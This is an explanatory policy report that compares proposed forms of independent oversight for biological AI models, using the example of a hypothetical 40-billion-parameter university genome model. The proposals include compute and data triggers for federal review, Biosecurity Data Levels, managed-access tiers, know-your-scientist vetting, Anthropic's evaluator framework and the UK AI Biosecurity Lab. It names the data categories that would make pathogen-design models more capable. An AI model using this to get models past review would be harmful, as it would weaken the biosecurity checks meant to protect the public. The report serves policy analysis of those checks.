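| Feature of formal review | Does it carry over? | What would have to change, and where does it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Yes, at national level | A committee inside the company would repeat the weakness of local boards. Reviewers would still depend on developers for access to models and data. |
| Compulsion | Yes, with a wider legal basis | The duty must not depend on federal grants, or it would miss most companies. It fails for models that foreign developers publish beyond the regulator's reach. |
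| Fixed criteria | Only in part | Reviewers can fix the tests, the evidence they require and the capabilities that concern them, but must update them often. A fixed numerical limit on the probability of an attack fails for now. |
| Power to stop | Yes, before release | Reviewers need to decide after training and testing, not only before work starts. The power continues after release for models that a company runs as a service, but fails once anyone can download the weights. |
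| Audit | Yes for hosted models, only in part for open ones | Auditors of a hosted model should test the working safeguards as well as read reports. For open weights they can check the release decision, but not what users later do with the model. |

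## What forms of independent oversight have been proposed for AI models?

Some proposals for overseeing AI models would have a model reviewed before its developer trains or releases it, while others would control the data that goes into it or who can use it. The proposals also differ in who does the reviewing, what reviewers can order and which developers they cover.

To see how the proposals differ, suppose a university group uses a federal grant to train a genome model with 40 billion parameters, as many as the largest version of Evo 2. The group trains it on nine trillion base pairs of public DNA, excluding viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The group has not built any of the model's designs in a laboratory, and it wants to publish the weights.

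### A federal agency that evaluates models before release

In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that voluntary assessment was not enough and that Congress should let a federal agency evaluate the most advanced biological models before release. The agency would develop its tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The tests would check, for example, whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading vaccines, and officials would decide in advance which results were worrying. If a model produced such results, the agency could restrict who used it. It could also require the developer to keep the weights private and offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests without downloading the model. The rules would apply to both companies and universities.

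A model would come under review if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations on biological data, or less computing on especially sensitive data, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread in a pandemic.

The computing trigger of 10²⁶ operations is far above the compute used to train the best-known biological models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of units of training data. For the largest Evo 2 model, this gives 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 2% of the trigger. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for its largest ESM3 model. The university's genome model matches Evo 2 in size and data, so the group could publish it without review. With the same data, the model would need about 1.9 trillion parameters to reach the trigger.

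The threshold was high partly because Bloomfield and colleagues had later models in mind, which they expected developers to build with more and more computing power. They also wanted regulators to have some freedom to change the definition. But *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already warned that rules written for language models may work less well for biological design tools, because these need less computing power and their developers often publish them openly.

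The 10²⁶ figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The same order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the genome model would exceed by a factor of about 20. The order only required developers to report to the government, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

The data trigger is better targeted. If the group had also trained its model on unpublished measurements of how mutations affect the spread of a human virus, the agency would test the model and could stop the group from publishing the weights. But Bloomfield and colleagues did not specify the smaller amount of computing, and officials would still have to decide which data counted as especially sensitive. The trigger also would not cover anyone who retrained the published model on virus genomes that are already public.

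### Extending dual-use review to computers and companies

Congress could instead expand an existing system. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short 2025 policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends extending federal dual-use oversight to computational (in silico) research and the private sector. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors work at the centre. The brief describes the risks at the time as low and leaves Congress to work out how the review would operate.

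If Congress used the procedure in the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, the group would have to state before it received the grant whether its model, regardless of size, could contribute to a dangerous outcome. If the group said yes, the university's institutional review entity would help assess the risk and the new federal panel would advise the funding agency. The agency could refuse the grant, or award it only if the group kept the weights private.

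The group would have to predict the model's abilities before training it, which is difficult. It could truthfully answer that it had left viruses that infect people out of the training data and did not expect the model to design them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) criticises dual-use policies for asking scientists whether they can reasonably anticipate a dangerous result, because people without the right expertise then have to apply vague standards. The university's committee would also need members who understood machine learning, which the present policy does not require.

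The threat of losing federal grants doesn't affect companies that have none, so Congress would have to create a legal duty with its own penalties, as it did for select agents. This duty would cover the protein-design start-ups that existing rules leave out, but also many harmless computational projects, which someone would have to clear quickly.

### Self-assessment with an independent check

RAND's Meselson Center developed a scheme that combines self-assessment with independent review to decide whether to publish its own biosecurity research. Under the scheme, described in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), the lead researcher assesses the work before, during and after the project, using five-point scales to rate how likely the findings are to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. A five-by-five grid then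 places the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can go ahead. With riskier work, the researchers may have to withhold methods or data, and in rare cases the institution may halt the project. An independent review entity oversees each step.

The university group might rate misuse of its genome model as very unlikely, but the worst possible harm as severe. A reviewer could challenge the likelihood rating and recommend holding back the weights. The group would repeat the assessment after training, when it would know much more about what the model could do.

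RAND designed the scheme for research findings, so applying it to a model's weights would extend it beyond its original purpose. The grid also cannot provide the missing evidence about how likely misuse is. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation. The independence of the check depends on the people an institution appoints, and an institution that dislikes the scheme can ignore it. However, a university could adopt something similar without waiting for Congress.

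### Controlling the most dangerous data

A model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, so another option is to control the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues have since proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Examples of data | Main controls |
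|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses change hosts or evade detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
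| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. They should not be able to export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so a group that used such data could finish its model but be unable to publish it.

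An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, regardless of who funded the work.

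This design is meant to avoid faults in older systems. NIH has both funded research and run much of the oversight of that research. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues think this gives too much authority to people who are not objective enough. They also cite complaints that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have little opportunity to appeal.

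There is some evidence that withholding data works. ESM3, like Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left out viral data. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But several models can predict how well viruses will grow using only ordinary sequences. If future models can predict dangerous properties from data that is already public, the levels will need revising.

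The proposed rules cover only newly created data, so they would not affect the university's genome model. Anyone could still download it and retrain it on virus genomes that are already online, but new measurements showing which mutations make a virus more dangerous would be harder to get. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues argue that controlling such data could make it safer to publish models openly.

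The burden would fall mainly on virologists. To reduce it, the government would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

### Controlling who can use a model

Managed access controls who can use the finished model without restricting the data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend matching the checks on users to the model's risk and to how much of the model they would receive.

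| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model? | Who can use it through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad genome or protein model with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Such users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
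| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Such users with a specific project | Such users with a reason to need it |

The university's genome model closely matches the example at level 2, so the group should not post the weights publicly. It would check each applicant's email address and institution, and use a licence that allowed sharing only with other legitimate users. Anyone could still use the model through an API. If the group later built some of the designs and showed that they worked, the model might belong at a higher level.

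At level 3, the group would also check an applicant's identity more thoroughly and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At level 4, it would verify the project, perhaps by speaking to one of the applicant's colleagues.

An API can widen access, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a large model themselves. It also lets the host notice odd patterns of use and keep the safeguards in place. But Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, and researchers in poorer countries could lose out.

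The weakness of NTI's managed access framework is that developers assign the risk level themselves, even though Carter and Butchello recognise that many developers lack the expertise and resources for a full risk assessment. A group that wanted to publish its weights could persuade itself that its model belongs in level 1. Managed access becomes independent oversight only if someone else, such as a funder or a hosting platform, checks the level.

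Academics also have little reason to choose managed release voluntarily. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward open code and open weights, and mostly would not count a managed release as a contribution. The laboratory would also have to keep paying to host the model. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing for hosting, which would address the cost but not the lack of credit from promotion committees.

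*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a larger role for universities and other research institutions, based on the know-your-customer rules that help prevent money laundering through banks. A scientist who wanted to use a biological AI model would apply through an institution, which would vouch for the scientist's identity and purpose. The organisation hosting the model would decide which institutions to trust, screen the model's outputs and monitor users for suspicious behaviour over time.

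If a scientist's outputs resemble parts of an influenza virus, a reviewer would probably let the work continue if the scientist is developing an influenza vaccine. If the stated purpose is to study mitochondria, which produce energy in cells, the reviewer would investigate. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused models could lose access for all its staff, and hosts could share lists of those they had excluded.

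This approach avoids having to judge every design by its sequence alone, which no current tool can do reliably. Hosts could also adopt it without a new law. But universities would be vouching for their own scientists, much as local committees do when they review their colleagues' experiments. Feldman and colleagues accept that a state could set up a front institution, and that a careful insider would be hard to catch.

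*Know Your Scientist* also states that the system fails if users can download the model. The university group would therefore have to host the model instead of publishing the weights as planned. The paper suggests that the government could require this for the most capable models through funding conditions or export controls.

### What Anthropic has proposed for large developers

The largest AI companies have begun to propose rules for themselves. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, states that "self-assessment is not enough". It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The university's genome model used about a fifth of that computing power, and the university would meet neither financial threshold, so the group could publish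 without review under the framework. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. It could generally publish what it liked, as long as it protected confidential information. This would improve on Anthropic's current arrangement with SecureBio, under which SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish.

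Anthropic also anticipates that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that pooled funding could keep evaluators from depending on any one developer.

The framework is less definite about stopping a dangerous model. It offers governments a choice of powers, including fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if something was wrong with the reports or the evaluation. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk if the company and the evaluator had both missed the danger.

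Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that, under his proposal, regulators could block both the training and release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

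Regulators with power over training could act before anyone could steal or misuse the finished model, though they would have less evidence. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so it would probably not affect the university group either.

### Are the companies writing rules to suit themselves?

Critics of such proposals suspect regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought this accusation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports objections to the November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He argued that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without explaining who would control the officials with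 the power to switch it off.

The worry about competitors is weaker for Anthropic's June framework, because its financial thresholds exempt almost all start-ups. It is stronger in the long run, because a start-up that grew large enough would have to produce safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports, as Anthropic already does. The provisions that would burden Anthropic are the evaluator's freedom to publish and the agency's power to halt releases, so a good test of its sincerity is whether it defends them when Congress drafts a law.

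The worry about officials applies to any regulator with the power to stop a model. Anthropic's framework includes some protections against this, such as making the agency go to court and letting developers challenge its decisions quickly. These protections would slow the regulator down, which is a disadvantage if a company is about to publish weights that nobody can take back.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Both critics worry mainly about losing control of AI, though, and a ban on superintelligence would not cover a small genome model.

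### How the designs compare

| Design | What triggers review? | Who reviews? | What can they order? | Who is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal evaluation | A very large training run on biological data, or a smaller one on sensitive data | A federal agency | Restricted access, or an API in place of open weights | Most existing biological models |
| Wider dual-use review | A researcher's prediction that the work could be dangerous | University committee, federal panel and funder | Changes to the project, or no funding | Researchers who see no danger in their work |
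| Self-assessment with a check | Any project at a participating institution | The lead researcher, then an independent entity | Limits on publication, or a halt | Institutions that do not take part |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | A plan to collect new pathogen data | Local or regional committees and a national board | Limits on who uses the data and what leaves the secure environment | Models trained on existing public data |
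| Managed access | A user's request | The developer or host, sometimes with the user's institution | Refusal or loss of access | Models whose weights are already public |
| Anthropic's June framework | Large training runs by companies with high revenue or spending | An outside evaluator, then a government agency | Fines, a halt to new releases or limits on existing models | Universities and small companies |
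| Amodei's November outline | A plan to train or use a frontier model | Government or authorised outside testers | A block on training or release | Developers behind the frontier |

Only managed access would clearly prevent the university group from posting its weights publicly. Wider dual-use review or an internal check might also prevent it, depending on how the reviewers judged the risk. Federal evaluation and Amodei's outline include the strongest legal powers over release, but they would probably not cover the group's model.

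Some of the designs would work better together. For example, data controls could keep the most dangerous measurements out of open models, while managed access could cover the few models trained on those measurements. A federal agency could also set the risk levels that NTI's framework leaves to developers.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it described as the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity. The lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description. It does not yet review AI models, and the description gives it no power to examine a model before release or to delay the release. The university group would therefore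 have no reason to submit its genome model to the lab.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The companies will contribute up to twice as much funding as the government, but mainly by providing their own products, which probably costs them less than the stated value. OpenAI is offering computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is offering model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will also collaborate on research.

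This support raises few problems for vaccine work, because the companies and the public both want that work to succeed. But it would become a serious problem if the government later asked the lab to judge whether the same companies' models were safe to release. The lab's scientists would depend on those models for their daily work, and a company could respond to an unwelcome finding by declining to renew the lab's credits. The lab might also fail to meet the criterion in Anthropic's own framework that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer. Staff can also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026).

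Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to receive another £120 million of public money, is a better candidate for reviewer. The new lab could lend it biologists and help design tests, as long as the institute kept control of the conclusions. The institute would still need a legal right to see models before release, because it now tests them under voluntary agreements.
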